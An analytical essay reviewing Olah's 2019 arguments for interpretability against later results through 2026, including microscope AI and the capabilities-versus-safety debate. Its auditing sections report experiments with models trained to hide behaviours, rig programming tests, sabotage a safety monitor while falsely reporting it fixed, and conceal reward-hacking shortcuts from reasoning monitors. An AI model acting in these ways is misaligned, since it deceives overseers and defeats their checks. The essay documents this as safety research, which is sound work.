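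Separating the two required testing the tools one at a time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to do this, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user, some quietly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using a stricter method on half of each group.

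An AI agent played the auditor. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and did not use the target's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings for a text, and the target continued them.

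The five tools that worked on the models' internals did worse. On the easiest quarter of the models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which altered the model's activations and was meant to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Under its influence, the models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

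Looking inside the model sometimes clearly helped. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations down into features, it succeeded in 8, because features related to governance and regulation led it to ask the right questions. With a tool that used only prompts, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the target presented answers rigged to pass a programming test as complete solutions. Sparse autoencoders revealed a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

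These results count against the 2019 argument. The stricter training taught the models only to keep their secrets in conversation, not to fool tools that read activations, yet the average benefit of those tools disappeared. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, as Sheshadri and colleagues admit. However, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, far from the strongest model available by late 2026, and a stronger one might have made better use of the clues. The contest example suggests that the auditor was partly at fault, since the tool had produced a good lead.

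Meanwhile, companies had started to audit models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own procedure on five variants of its model Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. In one conversation, a saboteur supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

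The agent's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found damning conversations with the other two, but these were lost in averages over thousands of transcripts, and Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This was an easy case, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. The mulligan Olah wanted had become a real step before release, but this test was an audit of behaviour, and the auditor didn't need interpretability.

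### Feedback on a model's reasoning

In discussing feedback on process, the post repeats a warning from the 2018 article about interpretability interfaces that a model might learn to look right without being right. Olah compared the method to asking students to show their work. Hubinger also mentions *model diffing*, a tool Olah's team was developing to compare the concepts used by two versions of a model. An overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training and correct it along the way. Wei Dai thought that reading a network as code and correcting it through feedback amounted to "programming by nudging", which seemed to him a very inefficient way to write a program.

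Seven years later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a test of something similar. Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. The report analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, terms related to these shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

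If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were silent, there were about 126 at the end, of which about 46 were silent. Anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

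Google's experiment concerned written reasoning, while Olah's proposal was about feedback on a network's internals, so the experiment doesn't show whether internals are harder or easier to fake than text. They may be harder to fake, because a model can leave a thought out of its text and still act on it, but can't leave out the activations that produce its answer. In practice, though, they may be easier to fake, because people read them through tools that miss a great deal.

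A developer might refuse to use the same tool for both auditing and feedback on process. According to a passage of the report quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning because it wants the reasoning to stay useful for catching misbehaviour. The same trade-off applies to tools that read internals. If developers train a model until a detector stops flagging it, the absence of flags is no longer good evidence in an audit. Olah lists auditing and feedback on process as separate benefits, but a developer who uses a tool for one may have to give up some of the other.

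## 2019 to 2026: microscope AI, or learning from a model without letting it act

Microscope AI, which Olah ranked last of the four uses, is a plan for getting the benefits of advanced AI without building an *agent*, a system that takes its own actions to reach a goal. Auditing and feedback on process, by contrast, both assume that somebody will eventually deploy the model. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah liked to point out that people in AI safety worried a great deal about reckless races, yet seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build agents.

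The plan has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict some body of data that people want to understand.
2. Leave its outputs unused, so that nothing happens in the world because of them.
3. Use interpretability tools to find out what the model learned about the data.
4. Act on that knowledge. (People would normally do this themselves, though the post also allows for some automated way of using it.)

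Take an invented model that predicts harvests in tonnes per hectare. Suppose its weights turn out to compute

harvest = 10 − 3 × acid × wet

where *acid* is 1 for a field with acid soil, *wet* is 1 for a rainy year, and both are otherwise 0. A farmer who only asks for predictions gets a 7 for an acid field in a wet year and a 10 for everything else. A farmer who reads the formula learns that acid soil matters only in wet years, and can decide when to spread lime without asking the model again.

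The first farmer uses the model as an *oracle*, a system valued for its answers. Olah explained the difference between an oracle and a microscope with Google Translate. As an oracle, it returns a translated sentence. Using it as a microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge it contains but does not output.

### Telescopes and typefaces

Olah said that the idea of microscope AI owed a lot to Shan Carter, who had launched Distill with him, and to the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen. Nick Cammarata, another interpretability researcher, coined the term. Olah had already compared neural networks to telescopes in his 2015 essay *Visualizing Representations*. An astronomer who watches how a telescope magnifies the sky learns something about the telescope, but learns far more remarkable things about the stars. Olah argued that pictures of a network's internals likewise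 teach people at least as much about the data as about the network.

One of Olah's examples was a map of Wikipedia. Google researchers had trained a network to predict which words appear in a passage, which gave them a list of numbers for every English article. Olah plotted a random sample and found that a large part of Wikipedia consists of sport, music, films, species and science. The amount of sport surprised him until he realised that athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often get their own articles. He had learned something about Wikipedia by looking at a network, though he wasn't sure the map was very useful.

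Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, contrasted two ideas of what computers are for. People can treat a computer as an oracle and outsource their thinking to it, or they can use it to find new ways to think. Carter and Nielsen preferred the latter, and their main example was a network that had learned from more than 50,000 fonts. It needs only 40 numbers to describe a letter, from which it draws all 4,096 pixels. To make a font bolder, their tool changes those 40 numbers:

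new font = old font + (average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts)

When the network makes a capital A bolder, it moves the bar down to keep the hole at the top open, as professional designers do to make the letter legible. Just thickening the lines would soon fill the hole. Nobody had programmed this rule, but it was only implicit in the network, so Carter and Nielsen had to notice it themselves. They hoped that future models would make such principles explicit.

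Networks can also learn things that people shouldn't believe. Carter and Nielsen mention photo-editing tools that made a face look more feminine when they added a smile, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. Someone who studied the network behind such a tool would learn something true about the photographs but might mistake it for a fact about faces.

### Advanced AI without an agent

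Microscope AI strengthened the case for interpretability where it had been weakest, in a future where alignment is so hard that inspecting an agent brings no benefit. If people can learn what they need by studying a model without letting it act, they don't have to align an agent, and interpretability tools are still valuable. Someone who thought that no agent would ever be safe could still support the research.

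This assumes that the model is safe to train, which readers of the 2019 post questioned. One asked whether Olah thought *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, generally produced more dangerous models than learning to predict data. Olah did, reasoning that agents trained that way could cause a much wider range of accidents. Other readers asked why researchers couldn't train such an agent, never connect it to anything, and study what it had learned. Another worry was that a large enough predictive model might be dangerous even without any connection to the world, because it could manipulate the researchers who looked inside it.

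A commenter called Gurkenglas thought that microscopes had a natural advantage over oracles, because developers must give an oracle an incentive to answer usefully, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand". The reply was that a microscope needs training too, and that a model trained to predict the next word also has an incentive to give good answers.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued more precisely that the safety would come from the model not working out the effects of its own outputs, because a system that never considers those effects can't plan to deceive or manipulate anyone. Agents can't have this property, since a robot can't vacuum a floor without predicting what its motors will do, but oracles can, depending on how people build them. A microscope is therefore safe only if the model learned about the world without modelling its own influence on it. Byrnes considered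 it an open question whether a safe way to train such a model exists.

Byrnes had once half-jokingly suggested training the model under encryption in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and digging up the computer to inspect it. Even then, a hostile model might have left manipulative traps on the hard drive for whoever read it. Gurkenglas proposed telling the model almost nothing about the universe, perhaps by training it on an abstract game, so that it couldn't tailor an attack to humans. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would make the model much less useful, because it would never learn what causes Alzheimer's disease.

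The trade-off is probably milder for narrow models. A network trained only on measurements of gene activity could learn something about a disease without learning anything about the people who will later inspect it. But a narrow model can also replace advanced AI for far fewer tasks.

### Would it work, and could it compete?

In 2020 Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. He discussed several of them, including microscope AI, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. He judged each of the 11 by whether its training objective was good, whether the resulting model would pursue that objective, whether training would be affordable compared with the alternatives, and whether the finished system could do what people want from advanced AI.

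Hubinger acknowledged that predicting data isn't a good objective in itself. The hope is that a model trained only to predict won't pursue goals at all. Developers would use interpretability tools to check the model for *optimisation*, meaning a search for the actions that best achieve some goal, and would stop if they found any. Hubinger saw two problems with this. It may be impossible to separate prediction from optimisation, because a model that can predict somebody's best move probably has to search for good moves. A model might also start to optimise, and even to deceive, before the tools could detect it.

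This makes microscope AI a poor fallback if auditing fails, because it also requires a successful audit, and that audit is just as vulnerable to deceptive models. If developers can't rule out deception, they can't be confident that they have built a microscope AI or that what they learn from it is true.

Hubinger was fairly optimistic about the cost of training, since language models such as GPT-3 had shown that developers could build powerful predictors. He didn't know how hard it would be to extract what the models had learned. His biggest doubt was whether better human understanding would be enough. It might be enough for a chief executive, who makes a few important decisions slowly, but probably not where an AI has to run a factory.

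Suppose a person needs ten minutes to apply knowledge gained through microscope AI to one decision. One person could make five such decisions a day in less than an hour, but 100,000 a day would require about 2,100 people working eight hours each.

Hubinger also suggested that people could use a microscope to learn how AI systems work, then use that knowledge to build a second system that is both safe and competitive. But keeping a model from acting doesn't limit what people do with the knowledge inside it. Somebody less careful could use the same knowledge to build a more powerful agent, and what people learned from a microscope trained on viruses might help with weapons as well as vaccines.

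Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, so he mostly bet on the other three uses. He still had some hope that machine learning researchers might turn away from agents. The 2019 post also describes a future in which one group of AI developers has excellent tools and a large lead over its rivals. That group might be able to rely on microscopes alone for quite some time, perhaps until it learned how to align agents.

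In 2022 a small discussion group rated microscope AI 17th out of 19 ways interpretability might help, according to *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. By 2026 the leading AI companies were all building agents.

This weakens the support microscope AI gives to the claim that interpretability is robustly beneficial. If alignment is very hard, microscope AI helps only if the leading developers choose to use it and nobody else overtakes them with an agent. It is still a coherent answer to how interpretability could help in such a world, but it requires more restraint than developers have shown.

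### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Some of the best evidence that people can learn something new from a network's internals comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the program's activations, although it had never seen a human game. This result was encouraging for people who feared that strong models would rely on concepts entirely foreign to humans, but it taught chess players nothing new.

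Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and chooses the best. Schut and colleagues recorded the activations along the chosen line and along worse ones. They then searched for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, that gave the chosen line the higher score at each step:

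v · z(chosen) > v · z(rejected)

Here z is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 5 on the chosen line and 2, 3 and 1 on the rejected one. The weights (0, 0, 1) then work, because they give 5 for the chosen line and only 1 for the rejected one. A v that works for many moves in a row may represent the idea behind a plan.

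It may also represent something useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered the candidates. They first checked whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether they could reconstruct v better from activation patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This second test removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would remain.

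Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated some of the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those positions, they tried a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
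| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

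Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right given that it had only four participants. All four studied positions that the method had selected, so their scores don't show how much they would have gained from studying AlphaZero's moves in other positions. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues argue that players at this level already do that.

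The study was only a partly successful test of microscope AI. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's internals to choose which positions the grandmasters saw, but the grandmasters learned from its moves, which are outputs. The method also doesn't describe concepts in words, and Schut and colleagues admitted that it wasn't clear what two positions illustrating the same concept had in common. The grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but they still couldn't replace it.

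### Reading models of cells and genomes

Biological models suit the proposal better, because many are predictors and biologists badly want to know what they have learned. But these models were never agents, so learning from them doesn't replace the use of an agent. A commenter on the 2022 list hoped that interpretability would "supercharge all of the sciences", but conceded that this wouldn't clearly make AI less likely to kill people.

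Some results so far confirm what biologists already knew. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes how researchers used sparse autoencoders on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. They found that the model recognises the boundaries between *exons*, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it processes the gene's message, and *introns*, the parts it cuts out. These boundaries were a good test of whether the tools could find real biology because biologists had known about them for decades.

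*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) comes closer to Olah's idea. It reports extracting a reusable algorithm for blood-cell development from the internals of scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells, and compressing that algorithm into an interpretable form. The paper describes this as the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model (a large model that people adapt to many tasks) through mechanistic interpretability. People can keep using an extracted algorithm without the model.

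Claims of new biology are harder to judge. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) maps 96,892 links between features in models of this kind. It classifies 29,864 of them, or 80.5% of the links with biological labels, as novel because they connect areas of biology that share fewer than three genes in reference databases. The paper offers these links as hypotheses to test. But a false connection learned by a model would probably be missing from the databases too, so it would also count as novel. The 1,142 pairs of areas that two different models both linked are better evidence, though models with similar training data can make the same mistakes.

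Researchers have not settled how much biology these models have learned. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) raises the possibility that their internals are statistical summaries that only happen to correlate with biological outcomes. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026) was still testing whether predictions built on these models relied on meaningful biological signals. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) finds the results on protein models promising and those on single-cell models more cautionary. It traces the mixed record to a basic limitation of interpretability, which explains "the model, not the world".

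The harvest formula has the same limitation. Perhaps the fields with acid soil also drain badly, and standing water rather than the acidity ruins their crops in wet years. The formula would still predict every harvest correctly, and a perfect interpretability tool would still recover it, but spreading lime would not save the crops. To discover this, the farmer would have to lime some of the fields and compare them with the rest.

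## 2019 to 2026: the argument that understanding models helps safety more than capabilities

Deliberate design, second on Olah's list, is the use of interpretability most likely to speed up AI. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, machine learning in 2019 relied largely on trial and error, with researchers trying many techniques on a benchmark and keeping whatever raised the score. Olah hoped better tools would show them why a model worked, so they could improve it deliberately. People who know why a system works should also have a better idea of when it will fail.

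Olah also expected a subtler benefit. In 2019 it was normal for researchers to know nothing about the inside of their own models. He thought that if they got used to understanding part of a model, not understanding the rest would start to bother them. He compared this to building bridges. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. After watching an engineer work out the loads, the same person would find a bridge built without calculations alarming.

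But tools that help people improve models will probably make AI more capable. Hubinger raised this problem in the post and acknowledged that interpretability probably does speed up capabilities. Olah agreed that this was a real downside but was willing to bet that the benefits were larger.

### The argument in full

Olah's bet depends on whether people who understand their models can out-design an automated search. The rival he had in mind was *neural architecture search*, in which a program tries out many network designs and keeps the ones that score best. His argument has five steps:

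1. Design based on understanding will either beat automated search or lose to it.
2. If it wins, AI progresses faster, but the field also switches to building systems that people understand.
3. That switch helps alignment more than the extra speed hurts it.
4. If it loses, interpretability doesn't speed anything up, and people can still use it for auditing.
5. Either way, interpretability does more good than harm.

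This argument appealed to people who disagreed about the future of AI because it didn't require them to predict which method would win. But it depends almost entirely on the claim that the switch is worth the extra speed, and the post contains little support for that claim beyond Olah's expectation.

The argument also leaves out the possibility that understanding could make trial and error more efficient without replacing it. A researcher could take a useful hint from an interpretability paper, go back to trying things, and produce a stronger model that is just as poorly understood as the last one. AI progress would then speed up without the field changing its methods.

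One commenter described almost exactly this scenario, in which theorists explain why the current best models work, and experimenters use the explanations to rule out many unpromising designs and search the rest faster. The experimenters soon have a better model that nobody understands, and the theorists have to start again. The commenter wasn't sure whether the world would be better off.

Olah defended the bet in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He wrote that trial and error was so far ahead as a way of designing models that interpretability would need a great deal of progress to compete. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant benefits, some of which had already arrived, before it sped up capabilities. He said he would be more cautious if it already seemed to be doing so. This position is sensible, but it makes the case for interpretability depend on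 the state of the field, which somebody would have to keep checking.

His best example of a capabilities gain was *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, a 2016 article he co-wrote about networks that generate images. Such networks often enlarge a small image by spreading each of its pixels over a patch of the larger one. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap at every second pixel, which then gets values from two patches while the pixels in between get values from only one. In two dimensions, this uneven overlap shows up as a checkerboard. Enlarging the image by ordinary resizing first, and then applying the learned filter, avoids the problem.

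Olah found it striking that this success had less to do with a benchmark than with getting models to do what people intended. That is true, but an image generator that doesn't produce checkerboard patterns is also a better image generator, so the safety gain and the capabilities gain are hard to tell apart even in his own example.

### Enough to build, too little to align

A commenter, Raemon, summarised the argument, and Hubinger confirmed the summary. Raemon found the argument interesting but was wary of how clever it was, and proposed a counterexample. Perhaps general intelligence can only come from designs that people understand moderately well, but those designs are still too unreliable to align. Interpretability would then provide just enough understanding to build the dangerous system.

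Hubinger answered first that evolution produced general intelligence through blind search, so opaque methods can probably produce it too, though perhaps much more slowly. Second, he argued that safety is a matter of degree. There are many paths to AGI, some shorter and some safer, and interpretability opens up additional safe ones. If one of these is also the shortest, even developers who care only about speed will take it.

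Time is worth more than this second answer implies. A slow road might have a 60% chance of disaster, and a new road that takes half as long might have a 40% chance. The new road is better if nothing else changes. But the slow road would give people extra years to reduce its risk, and if they could get it down to 30%, taking the new road would be a mistake.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected Raemon's framing of the problem. Shah argued that in nearly every branch of science and engineering, people make useful things by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately, while things assembled at random mostly fail or have side effects. On this view, the most direct effect of understanding AI better is that AI systems do what people want. Raemon's worry also requires that some intermediate level of understanding allows people to build powerful but unsafe systems, and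 that the field is currently below that level. Shah gave an argument much less weight for each additional assumption of this kind.

Shah also pointed out that if the dangerous level comes before the safe one, as in Raemon's picture, people will reach it on their way to solving alignment and die. The remaining options would be to rush through it or to work in secret until somebody knows how to build systems that are both capable and safe. Shah meant this as a sign that something was wrong with the picture, but four years later a well-known alignment researcher seriously proposed a version of the secrecy option.

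Discounting speculative harms is a good habit for someone choosing between projects, but it doesn't establish that a field is robustly beneficial as long as Raemon's harmful world remains plausible, and Raemon still gave that world a moderate probability. Shah also conceded that his own view would be less accurate if AI improved in a sudden jump, and whether it will is one of the questions people in AI safety disagree about most.

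### Two races

The disagreement is easier to understand by asking which comes first, developers reaching a dangerous capability or researchers finding a safety method good enough to handle it. Interpretability can make both happen sooner. The table shows two scenarios with invented dates.

| World | Dangerous capability | Safety method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware world, no interpretability | year 10 | year 12 | 2 years late |
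| Hardware world, with interpretability | year 9 | year 8 | 1 year early |
| Design world, no interpretability | year 10 | year 9 | 1 year early |
| Design world, with interpretability | year 6 | year 7 | 1 year late |

In the hardware world, AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, so interpretability saves them only a year. Safety researchers badly need a way to check what a model has learned, so interpretability saves them four years, and the world narrowly avoids a disaster.

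In the design world, developers are stuck on a flaw in how they build their models until an interpretability paper happens to reveal it, which saves them four years. Safety researchers save two years, but they mostly needed something other than interpretability and would have finished in time without it.

Interpretability helps safety in both worlds, so someone who looked only at the safety work would approve of it in either. Olah was in effect claiming that 2019 looked like the hardware world, which was reasonable at the time given how much better trial and error was working. However, his point about timing offers less protection than it seems to. In the design world, safety researchers could benefit from interpretability for four years before the paper that reveals the flaw comes out and still lose the race, because the safety method has to be finished first and an early start doesn't guarantee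 that.

If the two worlds were the only possibilities and being late were equally bad in both, interpretability would have positive expected value whenever the hardware world was more likely. But calling it robustly beneficial would require ruling out the design world.

### From reading a model to improving one

Steven Byrnes distinguished between understanding what a particular trained model's weights and activations do and understanding why a particular design or training method works well. He thought that understanding trained models was great for safety, while understanding design did a lot for capabilities and little for safety. He expected the machine learning community to make progress on design anyway, but thought that progress on understanding trained models might not happen unless people like Olah made it a priority.

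If knowing how trained models work were separate from knowing how to build better ones, researchers could study models without helping anyone improve them, which would save the argument. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second, and explained how.

A researcher running a typical machine learning experiment learns whether a change made the model better or worse, which is one or two bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so finding the best of 1,024 possible changes takes at least ten such answers, and usually far more. A researcher who could see what the change did inside the model might learn much more from each run.

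InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah's team was studying, has a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature. Adding neurons there might make a model better at detecting curvature. Olah immediately played this down. His team had spent a long time thinking about the model to reach one tentative suggestion, while someone else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

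Olah then said that the year before, he had asked machine learning researchers he respected, at leading groups, what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to suggest specific steps for improving their models. Olah concluded that once interpretability could do this, the field would grow much faster but would also start to help capabilities, which should probably have worried readers more.

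A small field that improves no models avoids accelerating AI but doesn't change how people build it. Deliberate design can become normal only if ordinary developers adopt it, and Olah expects them to when it gives them better models. The field's growth is therefore tied to faster AI progress, the harm it was supposed to avoid.

### H3 and Hyena

Until late 2022, the worry that interpretability would help capabilities was mostly theoretical. Then a paper introduced H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design partly inspired by interpretability.

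Most language models rely on attention, which compares each word of a text with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. H3 replaces most of the attention with a *state space model*, which carries a running summary along the text. The state space model's computation grows in proportion to n log n for a text of n words. Going from 1,000 words to 10,000 multiplies the computation by 100 with attention, but by about 13 with the state space model.

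*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* uses the papers' own words to show that two model designs, H3 and Hyena, drew on interpretability research. H3's designers used a test called associative recall, in which a model reads a list of pairs and then completes one of them. After "a 2, b 7, c 4, b", for example, the right answer is 7. The designers sketched how a small attention model could do this, and credited the idea to Anthropic's research on *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. Hyena later built on H3, and its paper acknowledges "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", the attention-based networks behind most language models.

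The 2019 argument left out this possibility. The designers used an idea about how existing models work to build a different kind of network, then trained it and measured its performance in the usual way. Their field did not switch to building systems that people understand.

It is harder to say how much the two designs mattered. According to the case study, they probably did not bring dangerous AI much closer, and this kind of network is unlikely to end up as the state of the art. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability with advances, but that as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had been used in the best models. Structure that people design into a network tends to become less useful as networks grow.

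Chan also warned against taking much comfort from this. If very few new ideas survive, each failure is weak evidence, and one success could have a very large effect. If one in fifty interpretability-inspired ideas makes a lasting difference, the chance that the first ten all come to nothing is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Ten failures in a row would therefore be likely even if a later idea changes the field.

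The related designs have also lasted better than the replies suggested. Mamba, a 2023 state space model that shares a lead designer with H3, was tested using tasks based on induction heads, and some large open models have since combined state space layers with attention. It is no longer safe to say that nothing came of this line of work, though this doesn't show that the designs would have come later without interpretability.

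One reader of the case study went further and thought the whole field did more harm than good. The reader argued that an insight can serve capabilities or alignment, and that capabilities are easier to improve and have more people working on them. The reader knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, *activation additions*, which steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. Others in the discussion named a few more. The reader advised studying something narrow and relevant to safety, such as how models represent values, because broad exploration mostly turns up things useful for capabilities.

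Another reader found a gap in this reasoning. If capabilities researchers already have many ways to make progress, one more may hardly help them, while alignment researchers who have no workable approach could benefit enormously from their first. The same discovery could therefore matter more to alignment, the smaller and harder field. This seems right, and it is one of the better arguments for interpretability in the debate, but it holds only if the discovery gives alignment researchers a workable approach.

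### Whether to publish

In spring 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long praised interpretability in public, wrote *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He still supported the research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities. He also accepted that secrecy would hold back a field that needed to grow. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a strategic difference, it would lead to serious capabilities advances before it saved anyone. He therefore thought researchers would need to stop publishing before those advances came.

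Soares proposed a network of people at different organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it far more important for people doing direct capabilities research to keep their work private, and said anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with them.

The two invented races show why this choice is difficult. In the design world, keeping the crucial paper private leaves the dangerous capability at year 10. Even if secrecy delays the safety method from year 7 to year 8, the method still arrives two years before the capability. In the hardware world, there was little to keep secret. Suppose secrecy there returns the dangerous capability from year 9 to year 10 but delays the safety method from year 8 to year 11, a year too late. People have to decide whether to keep work secret before they know which world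 they live in, and the wrong choice is disastrous in either.

Some replies to Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* questioned what success in interpretability would look like. Soares seemed to imagine a few big insights that a small group could keep to itself. One commenter thought of interpretability as software, which gets good because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The commenter would happily accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so.

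Another commenter reported an argument that undercuts Olah's reason for optimism in 2019. The argument was that trial and error had prevailed because trials were cheap. As models become larger, each trial costs more, so developers may start looking elsewhere for ideas, and interpretability would be an obvious source.

Some people also worried that researchers who fear AI would be the most likely to comply with calls to hold back, so people who don't think there is a problem might make the fastest progress.

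Later that April, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, discussed publication at length and agreed that interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities so far. But they suspected that it would become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety. If so, it may have contributed little only because the tools were still too weak to be much use for either.

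Suppose that understanding of quality u advances safety by k × u and capabilities by m × u. When u is close to zero, both effects are close to zero, whatever k and m are. The record up to 2023 is therefore almost no evidence about whether k or m is larger, which the case for interpretability depends on. Safety researchers who pointed out that nothing bad had happened often also admitted that nothing very good had happened.

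Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that researchers show potentially risky results to a few trusted people first and publish other results widely. They expected a handful of publication decisions to account for most of the effect, so someone who had safely published five minor results shouldn't conclude that publishing a major one would be safe too.

They also asked other researchers for their opinions. Richard Ngo thought that publishing nearly all of this work was straightforwardly good, and that people had much bigger things to worry about. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish. He wanted a large, thriving field that values understanding. He thought newcomers worried far too much about accidentally advancing AI, and wrote that "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. He expected interpretability,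 if it succeeded, to help both capabilities and alignment, but thought it was a much better bet than most capabilities work.

Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability deserved to be singled out for its risks. He argued that any basic research on machine learning carries similar risks, and that many methods that make models easier to interpret also make them perform worse. Training from human feedback, by contrast, had begun as alignment research and was already changing the world. Casper thought that when work is too risky to publish, it is often better to do something "more robustly good" instead.

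Another contributor thought interpretability had been harmless because it still worked very poorly. This researcher guessed that to detect deception reliably, people might have to understand language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by hand and without training. Anyone who knew that much could probably also build far more capable models.

Ngo came closest to defending the field's reputation as robustly beneficial. Nanda argued well for a weaker claim, that interpretability will do some damage but is worth it. Someone can accept that claim and fund the field generously, but a pessimist who expects the damage to be large no longer has a reason to agree.

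### Measuring the side effects

Some people thought the debate had too many thought experiments. Replying to a separate request by Soares that people stop advancing capabilities, one commenter wrote that research on transparency, an older word for interpretability, had a record of "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". A machine learning researcher who posts as Dan H made much the same claim on the Effective Altruism Forum, and proposed testing it by checking whether progress on a research problem that improves a measure of safety also improves measures of general ability. If it doesn't, that is reasonable evidence of differential progress.

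A tool that searches a model for *trojans*, hidden triggers that somebody has planted, passes the test if it finds more of them and the model's coding score stays the same. Dan H distrusted common sense about deep learning, having seen methods work for reasons that were still unclear afterwards. A test like this is certainly better than a researcher's assurance that the work is safe.

It would have missed H3, however, because finding induction heads in a language model doesn't raise that model's scores. The effect came later, when other people read the research and built a different model. Measuring that effect would require tracing ideas from paper to paper and estimating what designers would have done without them. The commenter who cited the clean record got Hyena as a counterexample, along with the more basic objection that interpretability is supposed to help people steer AI systems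 and make them more reliable, and that developers will pay for this whether or not they care about safety.

### Design becomes a business

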